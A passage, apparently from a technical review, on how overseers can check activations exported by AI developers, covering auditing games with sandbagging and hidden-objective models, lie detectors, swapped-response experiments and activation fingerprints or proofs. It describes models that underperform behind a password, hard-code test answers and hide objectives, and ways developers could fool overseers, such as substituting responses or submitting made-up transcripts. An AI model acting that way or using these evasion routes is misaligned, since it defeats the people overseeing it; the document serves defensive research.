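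Under the new protocol, the provider and the auditor agree on a much larger set of candidate queries. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches only those answers through private information retrieval, a way to read database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the provider combines it with the whole database, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

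Under the protocol, the provider can't find out which answers the auditor has read, so it can't alter only those. To pass reliably, it must look fair across the whole candidate set, with a margin in case the random subset looks worse than the rest. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough to pass with a chosen probability. It doesn't rule out passing with fewer, so it isn't strictly a lower bound on the effort of cheating, as the paper describes it.

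The more answers a provider changes, the more likely the auditor is to notice one by using check queries whose answers it already knows. In a simulation using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will be rearrested, a provider that wanted to hide half of its model's racial disparity had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 50 check queries, the calculated chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. In a collection of social media posts where the smallest language group made up only 8% of the candidate set, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

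The size of the candidate set explains only part of the COMPAS result. The set was twice as large as the audit sample, so changing twice as many answers would have left the altered share the same. The share doubled because the provider couldn't reach the margin it needed and removed all of the disparity from its answers instead of half of it.

The protocol does not ensure that the answers come from the model customers use. A provider can answer every candidate query with a model that looks better, and the auditor would need independently obtained answers to detect the substitution.

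An overseer could in principle fetch activations in the same way, but the amount of data would be a serious obstacle. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, while the activations for a single token in Llama 3 70B take about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. The largest database timed in the paper, at 8 gibibytes, would hold the activations for about 6,500 tokens, and one lookup in it took 3.6 seconds.

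### Genuine data from a flattering model

A developer that expects the overseer to spot false data may do better by choosing a model that favors it than by falsifying anything. It has this choice because many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to exploit this. In hard manipulation, a developer trains a model normally and then edits its parameters to change a particular result. In soft manipulation, it trains many models by defensible methods and submits the one that gives the result it wants.

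The table shows which of these an auditor could identify. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Black-box queries | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code | Identified | Passes |
| A search plan registered in advance | Identified | Identified |

An audit of the data and code doesn't detect soft manipulation, because the company leaves out the other models it tried, and an auditor who retrains the submitted model gets the same model back. Activations don't appear in the table, but checking whether they are authentic wouldn't help either, since a hand-picked model produces genuine activations.

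Chou and colleagues tested soft manipulation on four standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest, training roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models on each. They accepted any model that scored within 1% of a good-faith choice. One accepted model reversed the decision for 4.6% of people in the income data, and another did so for 48.5% in a small German credit dataset. Requiring good results on several measures lowered these figures to 3.4% and 35.0%.

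Their main remedy is for the company to register its search plan before it starts searching. An auditor with access to the data and code can then confirm that the submitted model came from that plan. They think this is simple and takes few resources for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. It fits deployed products less well, because companies keep updating them and may change what the model is meant to predict. For these products, they suggest keeping dated versions so that the parties to a dispute can examine the model that made the decision. They reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting where registration was compulsory.

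The experiments used small models trained on tables of data, and the paper cautions that language models may behave differently. No developer will train 2,400 frontier models to select one that looks good, but it could save many versions of one model during training, or fine-tune it in many ways, and export activations from whichever version gives the cleanest probe readings. A plan registered before a safety evaluation could at least specify how the developer will choose the version it submits.

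### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software recognised a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

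Two kinds of official testing should have caught the problem after the cars went on sale. Carmakers had to test their own vehicles, and EPA tested a few dozen a year in its laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither found anything wrong. In the sampling formula, r was close to zero, so running the same test on more cars would have achieved little.

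Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit group, made the discovery by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens failed but a BMW met the standard, which suggests that clean diesel was technically possible and that Volkswagen had another reason to cheat. Yacobucci points out that the software could have allowed better performance or fuel economy. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that a recall would fix. It admitted the cheat only after EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

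In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car sold in the United States. Honda had settled a defeat-device case for $267 million in 1998, so Volkswagen may well have underestimated what detection would cost.

The comparison with AI is weakest on independent measurement, which was the road test's main strength. The researchers could drive the cars and attach their own instruments, but an overseer can't do that with a closed model on someone else's machines. Nitrogen oxide emissions also have a legal limit in known units, whereas someone has to interpret a model's activations.

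Volkswagen's cars emitted less pollution when they detected a laboratory test, so the laboratory's readings were accurate but didn't reflect emissions on the road. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that behaves better when it detects a test, and genuine activations might help to expose it.

Volkswagen also installed its software deliberately. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone has produced similar behaviour in current frontier models. A fine can't deter a company from a deception it doesn't know about, though it may give the company a reason to look for one. A developer looking for such deception would want genuine activations as much as the overseer does.

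### From classifiers to activations

Theory can show how many checks an overseer needs under stated assumptions and which kinds of test a well-informed developer can always pass, but not what a particular company stands to gain by falsifying what it shows or how likely a check is to detect false activations.

Most of these results also concern the outputs of classifiers, where each answer is yes or no and a dishonest developer only has to flip it. Fake activations would probably be harder to pass off on an overseer who has the weights and the input, because the overseer can repeat the calculation and check hundreds of thousands of numbers per token. An overseer without the weights has much less to compare them with. Finding out how often such an overseer would notice a false report requires experiments, including some in which researchers swap a model's responses.

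## Experiments: whether seeing internals exposes false reports

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor without a model's weights can tell whether a reported response belongs to the query, and how this changes as the auditor gains access to more of the model. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

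### Catching a swapped response

Each classifier took five numbers as input and answered yes or no. It had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, followed by a logit, a raw score whose sign decided the answer. The researchers trained every classifier on its own randomly generated data, so no two had the same weights.

To falsify a response, the simulated developer searched a pool of 2,000 inputs for those that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence, and chose the one closest to the real query. It then reported what the model had computed for that input. The reported activations therefore came from the right model and were consistent from layer to layer, but they were for a different query.

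The auditor was a small neural network that received the query and the reported response and classified the response as honest or swapped. The researchers trained it on labelled examples from about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested it on about 240 others, with new queries.

With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), no matter how much data it had. A "yes" contains nothing that ties it to a particular query. Averaged over all data amounts and auditor sizes, adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05.

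Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, meaning that an auditor given one swapped and one honest response would rate the swapped one as more suspicious about 69% of the time. The average includes auditors with very little training data, which stayed near chance even with full access, so the better-trained auditors averaged higher.

### Why the layer nearest the input helps

Each of the 32 numbers in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of the query's five numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Later layers can discard whatever doesn't affect the answer. So if the developer ran a different input, the first layer is the most likely place to find traces of it that don't fit the query. Goyal and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it separately.

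The mismatch was still hard to spot because the developer had picked a similar input and the auditor didn't know the classifier's weights. The same first-layer numbers could be correct for one classifier and wrong for another.

These figures also depend on the order in which the researchers added layers. They worked from the output inward, so 0.05 is what the first layer contributes to an auditor that already has the others, and it might have contributed more on its own. If a new layer did not improve validation results, they kept the previous auditor, so extra access had little chance of lowering the score.

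The auditor improved little with more than about 100 queries per classifier. By then it had trained on about 105,000 honest examples and as many false ones, and it probably had little left to learn from more five-number inputs. It still lacked the weights of each new classifier, and it couldn't get them from queries to other classifiers. Larger auditors rarely did much better either.

The experiment used the extra queries to train the auditor and scored its judgments one response at a time, so the result doesn't show that a real overseer should stop after 100 checks. Repeated checks on the same developer can still help, unless they all share the same error.

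### Lies by language models

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell when a language model was lying. In this task, nobody falsified any data, and the researchers themselves ran four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5).

The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek was "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor received the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction.

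The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest auditor.

| What the auditor receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for missing the layer closest to the output. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. Depth probably matters less here than in the small classifiers because each layer of a language model adds its results to those of earlier layers, so the late layers still contain much of what the earlier ones computed.

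Mistral was an exception. The auditor scored 0.88 on it with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one layer, so a rule about access based on the other three models would have been wrong for Mistral.

The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies it hadn't trained on. In one, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it denies knowing the answer, and in a third, it claims the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

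On wrong answers given under a harmful purpose, auditors with access to hidden layers scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Auditors without that access scored slightly higher on the same lies, at 0.57 and 0.56. Training on more transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.02 to 0.03 for auditors with access. Some detection still carried over, since the auditor scored 0.87 on Qwen's denials of knowledge.

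The likely explanation is overfitting. When a model lied in the training transcripts, its context contained an instruction to deceive. The auditor never saw the text of that instruction, but the instruction could still affect the activations, so the auditor may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

### When access adds little

In a third task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between how often a classifier gives a positive result for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers for this, with gaps of many sizes. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. Using a larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

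This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, and more outputs give more accurate averages. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor might sometimes accept more data or computing power in place of access that a company doesn't want to give.

The developer in this task answered every query truthfully, so the results understate the risk of that trade. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a well-informed platform can choose its answers to look fair. If a platform did this, more queries would give the auditor a more precise but still wrong estimate. An auditor who accepts the trade therefore needs another way to check that the answers are truthful.

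### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a problem in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to exploit such preferences, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this objective.

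Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. The team limited to the public interface failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes success largely to samples of the training data, and the losing team had neither these samples nor the weights. The game therefore can't show that weights or activations would have been enough on their own, although people often cite it as strong support for deeper access. It also involved only one model and four teams.

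*Diff Mining* later found traces of the planted beliefs in the model's logits, including words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" that match beliefs on the list. An overseer may therefore not always need activations to find this kind of objective. However, the list was already public by then, so this was not a blind test.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar game on a much larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model and had one additional tool at a time. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

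With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second language model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. No tool that read or altered activations did as well overall. Such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confession.

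Failures often came from how the agent used the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. A tool for reading activations found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

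These results are evidence against the assumption that more access always improves an audit, but they come mainly from tests of versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such tools better.

### The sandbagging games

Britain's AI Security Institute organised a contest about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming. Two models, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them features that might look suspicious.

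The blue team had the weights and ran the models itself, so the activations it saw were authentic. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
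|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

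The deception probes had suggested the opposite. The team had trained them on the difference between a model's activations when it played an honest character and when it played a dishonest one. The probes' scores were clearly elevated on Cedar across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The team had no dependable way to tell the correct warning about Cedar from several bad readings. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off false alarms. Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The final-layer probe on Oak didn't work at all, since its score failed to rise when the team asked the model to underperform.

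Yew is perhaps the most instructive case. The red team made it by taking Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and inserting layers that did nothing. The blue team had an ordinary copy of the same model as its trusted reference, but Yew appeared to be larger, so the team expected it to perform better and found its mistakes suspicious.

Permission to train the models helped more than reading their activations. In the second phase, the team trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and checked whether its score jumped, which exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points. The method can mislead, since Baobab was honest but still gained 10 points on a set of science questions. An overseer that receives only exported activations can't use it.

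Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often such an audit would succeed, because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. The team's percentages are probably exaggerated too, because the rules required at least 90% for each sandbagger and no more than 50% for each honest model. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model. The red team was also forbidden to train its models against the probes, which made this an easier test of the probes than a determined developer could set.

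### Authentic activations can mislead

The swapped responses were an example of activation spoofing. An overseer can also draw the wrong conclusion from authentic activations, meaning those that come from exactly the declared computation. The lie detector that failed on new kinds of lie and the probes that reacted to Baobab's double negatives both used authentic data. Earlier experiments cited by Taylor and colleagues also found that models can be made to mislead monitors of their activations.

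False activations and misleading ones need different remedies. A method that proves where activations came from, such as recomputation, can expose false ones, but in the sandbagging games it would have confirmed that the activations behind every misleading reading were genuine. To guard against misleading activations, an overseer needs to test its probe on the same model, using cases where the truth is known and the situations are close to the ones it cares about.

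This is especially a problem for non-cooperative access. The auditors in the lie-detection task and the sandbagging games could fit probes to each model only because they could run chosen inputs through it. An overseer that collected activations from a running machine without the developer's help would struggle to interpret them unless it could also send its own inputs.

Tools that describe activations in words don't remove this difficulty. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several ways to detect flattery, lying and cheating by the model Qwen3.6-27B. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.796. A more capable outside model that read only the transcript averaged 0.828.

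The best result, 0.907, came from training Qwen itself to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing Qwen's weights seems to have helped the observer. The comparison covers one model, and the test for cheating had only 40 examples. To build such an observer, an overseer would need the weights or a developer willing to do the training, and would have to accept that the training also changes the model.

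### A developer that adapts

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which responses are false and which models are sandbagging, so they can count an auditor's mistakes and compare kinds of access on the same cases. This is rarely possible in a real audit. The error rates are harder to apply elsewhere, because they depend on how the researchers designed the deception.

Goyal and colleagues also tried a version of the swapped responses in which the developer ignored confidence and used the closest input with the opposite answer. These inputs tended to lie near the boundary between yes and no, where logits are close to zero, so an auditor with the logit could detect nearly all of the swaps. When the developer also matched the confidence, the logit added only 0.08 on average.

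Even then, the falsifier followed one fixed rule and never adjusted to the auditor, which had trained on many labelled examples of this kind of swap. A real developer could study the overseer's methods and change its own, and a real overseer would be unlikely to have a thousand similar models with every false report marked. Both differences suggest detection would be harder in practice.

A better detection method might let the overseer learn more from the same access, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower limit. They also expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single output. That is plausible, but the developer in their experiments never tried to invent activations, and they didn't repeat the swap on a language model.

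## Tests of methods for checking exported activations

An overseer with a copy of the weights can run the declared model on the same input and compare the results with what the developer reported. This is a much stronger test than the auditors in those experiments had. Researchers have built several versions of it, mostly for customers who want to know whether a hosting company is running the model they pay for. An overseer can use the same methods, but it has to guard against more than the substitution of a cheaper model.

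### How much data an export involves

One layer of Llama 3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 16 KB per token for one layer and about 1.3 MB for all 80 layers. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes up a few kilobytes as text and 1.3 GB as a full set of activations.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TOPLOC* that storing the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes, at 16,384 bytes per token. Storing all 80 layers would take about 537 terabytes. A popular chatbot handles 100,000 queries in well under an hour.

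A developer can send less data by exporting activations for only a few conversations, or by sending a fingerprint, a short summary that changes when the activations change. Probes can't be applied to a fingerprint, but an overseer that reruns the model to check one gets the full activations as a by-product and can apply its probes to those. If the overseer has the weights and the exact text, it doesn't need the developer to send the activations at all. The fingerprint is still useful as evidence of what the developer's own machines computed.

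### Rerunning the model

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested a simple fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. It works as follows:

1. The developer and the overseer agree on a random seed. Both use it to generate the same table of multipliers, P, which turns an activation of several thousand numbers into a list of k numbers. In the main comparisons, k was 2, 8 or 32.
2. While the model writes its reply, the developer takes the activation a for a token, computes f = Pa and sends f to the overseer.
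3. The overseer feeds the prompt and the finished reply into its own copy of the declared model and obtains its own activation, â.
4. The overseer computes f̂ = Pâ and measures the distance between f and f̂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
5. It averages the distances over several tokens. If the average is above a threshold, it treats the reply as suspect.

The rerun takes less computing time than the original because the reply already exists. A model generates a reply one token at a time, but it can process a finished one all at once, typically with three to five times the throughput. Checking every token would therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing time needed to generate the reply, and an overseer would normally check only a sample.

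Suppose an activation consists of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and k is 2. The first number in the fingerprint is (a + b − c − d)/2, and the second is (a − b + c − d)/2.

| Source of the activation | Activation | Fingerprint | Distance from the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rerun | 2.02, −1.00, 0.49, 2.98 | −1.225, 0.265 | |
| Developer running the declared model | 2.00, −1.00, 0.50, 3.00 | −1.250, 0.250 | 0.03 |
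| Developer running a compressed model | 2.30, −0.80, 0.10, 2.80 | −0.700, 0.200 | 0.53 |

If honest runs never gave a distance above 0.05, the overseer could set its threshold there, and the honest developer would pass while the other would fail.

The fingerprint loses information. In this example, adding the same amount to all four numbers would leave it unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that random projections roughly preserve the distances between long lists of numbers. A large difference is therefore unlikely to disappear by chance, and averaging over tokens makes a miss even less likely.

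### Why honest runs differ

The threshold is necessary because two runs of the same model often give different numbers, even without tampering. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

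Small differences like this can change which token scores highest, and every later token is then generated from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the source of that experiment, points out that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions.

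The lab also wrote software that gives identical results for any batch size. If a developer and an overseer both used it on the same kind of chip, the overseer could require an exact match instead of using a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues expect that real services will continue to mix chips and software, so checks will have to allow for some variation.

This tolerance can be a weakness. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by pooling runs on different GPUs, including some that split the model across four GPUs. They left one honest set-up out of the main pool. It ran Qwen3-30B with different software, and in a related test based on tokens it deviated about as much as a set-up with a real fault. An overseer who accepted such software would let more cheating through, but rejecting it could mean accusing an honest developer.

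### How well fingerprints work

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated about a million tokens per model in each of nine set-ups. In one set-up, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model slightly worse. Activation-DiFR detected this with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens, counting only thresholds that raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. Detection took about four tokens on Qwen3-30B, the noisiest model.

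A subtler change was to compress the model's cache, the stored results from earlier tokens, to 8 bits. To detect this in Qwen3-30B with an AUROC of 0.999, the overseer needed only 0.28 bytes per token from the developer if both used the same type of GPU, but 7.25 bytes if the developer's GPU was an older type than the overseer's. Both amounts are small, but the difference suggests that an overseer should try to match the developer's hardware.

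Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, needed about twice as much data on matching hardware and more than four times as much on different hardware. Once every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the last layer, which rounding affects less than small values. It encodes them and their positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. For the 100,000 queries above, these fingerprints would take up about 3.3 GB instead of 6.7 TB.

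To check a TOPLOC fingerprint, the overseer reruns the model and compares the 128 values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a string of digits. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. In tests across several GPUs and types of attention software, at most 28 exponents differed in honest runs, and at least 125 differed when a different model had written the reply.

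In the test most relevant to an overseer, Ong and colleagues added a prompt that the checker didn't know about, such as a short instruction to always praise tacos. This caused at least 67 mismatches, far above the limit. Supplying activations from a different input creates a similar discrepancy, so rerunning the model should catch it easily. By comparison, Goyal and colleagues' auditors, who didn't have the model's weights, often missed swapped responses.

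TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues caution that small changes to a prompt or slight additional training would be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold doesn't work for minor changes such as compressed weights.

Both methods check only the activations that go into the fingerprint. TOPLOC uses activations from the last layer, so a match wouldn't directly verify activations the developer exported from layer 40. An overseer interested in layer 40 should ask for a fingerprint of that layer, or use the activations from its own rerun.

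### Checking without a copy of the weights

Few developers of closed models will hand over their weights, so other methods let an overseer check a computation without holding the full model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a random path through the network. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and, for each reply, a commitment to every activation. The overseer picks one number in the output at random. The developer reveals that number, the numbers in the previous layer that went into it and the relevant weights, and the overseer repeats that small calculation. The overseer then picks one of the numbers in the previous layer and repeats the check, continuing back through the layers to the input.

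With the path method, committing to the activations of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, an earlier system that proves every step of the computation, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof. The path method sends more data than zkLLM, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB, and each check reveals some of the model's weights.

The method works best when a developer runs a different model and submits that model's real activations, because the discrepancies are then widespread. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5%, and found measurable differences in every block of layers. They also tried several ways of forging activations, and none succeeded.

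Checking paths is much weaker against a developer that changes very little. If the developer alters a single number in a layer of N numbers, each path has at most a 1/N chance of passing through it. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, an overseer would need at least 2,800 independent paths for a 50% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues regard security for language models against a developer that can falsify anything as an open problem.

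Another proposed arrangement uses two competing servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers disagree, the overseer can find out which is right in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the model's size. This could suit a developer that rents machines from two cloud companies, although both companies would need the weights.

Another option is to rerun the model where the weights already are. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a model's layers into blocks. The company stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends the client a hash of each. The client later picks a block at random, and a secure enclave on the company's machines reruns it. The client learns only whether the stored activations were correct within a tolerance, and never sees the weights.

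Checking one block at a time allows the use of a small enclave, in this case one with 16 GB of memory. It also makes lying harder, because the output of one block is the input of the next. A company that falsifies the activations at one boundary has to keep both neighbouring blocks consistent with them. The chain starts from the client's own input, and the company has to publish a hash of the model's weights in advance.

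For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, recording the activations made inference 4% to 15% slower and took up 0.8 to 3.8 MB per request. Checking a request took 6 to 27 seconds, compared with about a third of a second to run it originally. That would be slow for routine use but easily manageable for an auditor checking a few hundred requests.

Low numerical precision is a more serious problem. Most models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Jin and colleagues found that activations from honest reruns in this format could differ by about as much as an attacker would need to change them to alter the model's answer, so no threshold could reliably separate honest reruns from tampering. They conclude that a company should use at least float32, which takes twice as much memory, but commercial services often compress their models to save memory.

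This is consistent with the good results for Activation-DiFR in bfloat16. Compressing a model changes nearly every activation, and these changes add up over several tokens, whereas someone who wants to change one particular answer can look for the smallest alteration that works. Jin and colleagues add that finding this alteration takes time, and a service usually has to answer at once. But a developer that sends activations to an overseer days later has no such deadline.

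### What proofs of inference cost now

A cryptographic proof of inference is the most rigorous alternative. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves, for each reply, that the committed model gives that reply to the prompt. The overseer can check the proof without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and considered such systems impractical. These proofs are now practical for audits, though probably not yet for every request to a large service.

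*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a full sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents per sequence at public GPU prices. With a model of this size, proofs would cost about $6,400 for the 100,000 queries in the storage example, or about $205 for a random sample of 3,200 queries.

Sable has two drawbacks for closed models. First, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a developer's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Second, the proofs apply only to a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout, because ordinary rounding is too irregular to prove exactly. This version's most likely token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions. The developer would have to serve this version to customers for the proofs to cover the model they use.

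Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent system, hides the weights. It has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens per second on one GPU. It uses a whole-number version of the model, and by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text.

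Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the whole-number version. The service runs normally and records its intermediate results, and the developer later proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within ordinary rounding. The default settings reliably detect cheating only if at least half of the computation is wrong. Detecting it reliably when only a tenth is wrong would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. In the main test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

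*NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of each layer separately. Its proofs are under 4 KB. Proving the feed-forward part of one layer takes about 6.3 seconds for layers up to 768 numbers wide, which is less than a tenth of the width of Llama 3 70B.

The table compares the main methods. The figures come from different models and computers, so they show only rough differences in scale.

| Method | Data produced | Extra work for the developer | What the overseer needs |
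|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection (Activation-DiFR) | 0.3 to 7 bytes per token to detect a compressed cache | One small multiplication per fingerprint | The weights and the exact text |
| Largest values (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 0.26 milliseconds per token | The weights and the exact text |
| Random path | 3.4 MB per path | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations | A commitment to the weights |
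| Blocks rerun in an enclave | 0.8 to 3.8 MB per request | 4% to 15% more time | A hash of the weights and an enclave it trusts |
| Full proof, weights not hidden (Sable) | 135 MiB per 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times the running time | A commitment to the weights |
| Full proof, weights hidden (FlashProve) | 18.8 MB per request | 71 to 93 times the time to read the text | A commitment to the weights |

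The two full proofs cover the model's output and aren't designed to deliver activations to a probe. But Sable's proof also commits to the intermediate results, so a developer could in principle reveal one layer's results, or include the probe in the computation and prove its reading. Including the probe would let an overseer learn what it had detected without seeing the weights or the activations.

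### What a passed check proves

If the activations match, the overseer knows that the declared model produces them when it processes the declared text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a match as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

The difference arises because a language model can process any text, including text written by a person or by another model. If a developer gives an overseer a harmless conversation that an employee made up, the declared model can process it and produce activations, and the overseer's rerun will match them perfectly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for all methods that compare activations after the fact.

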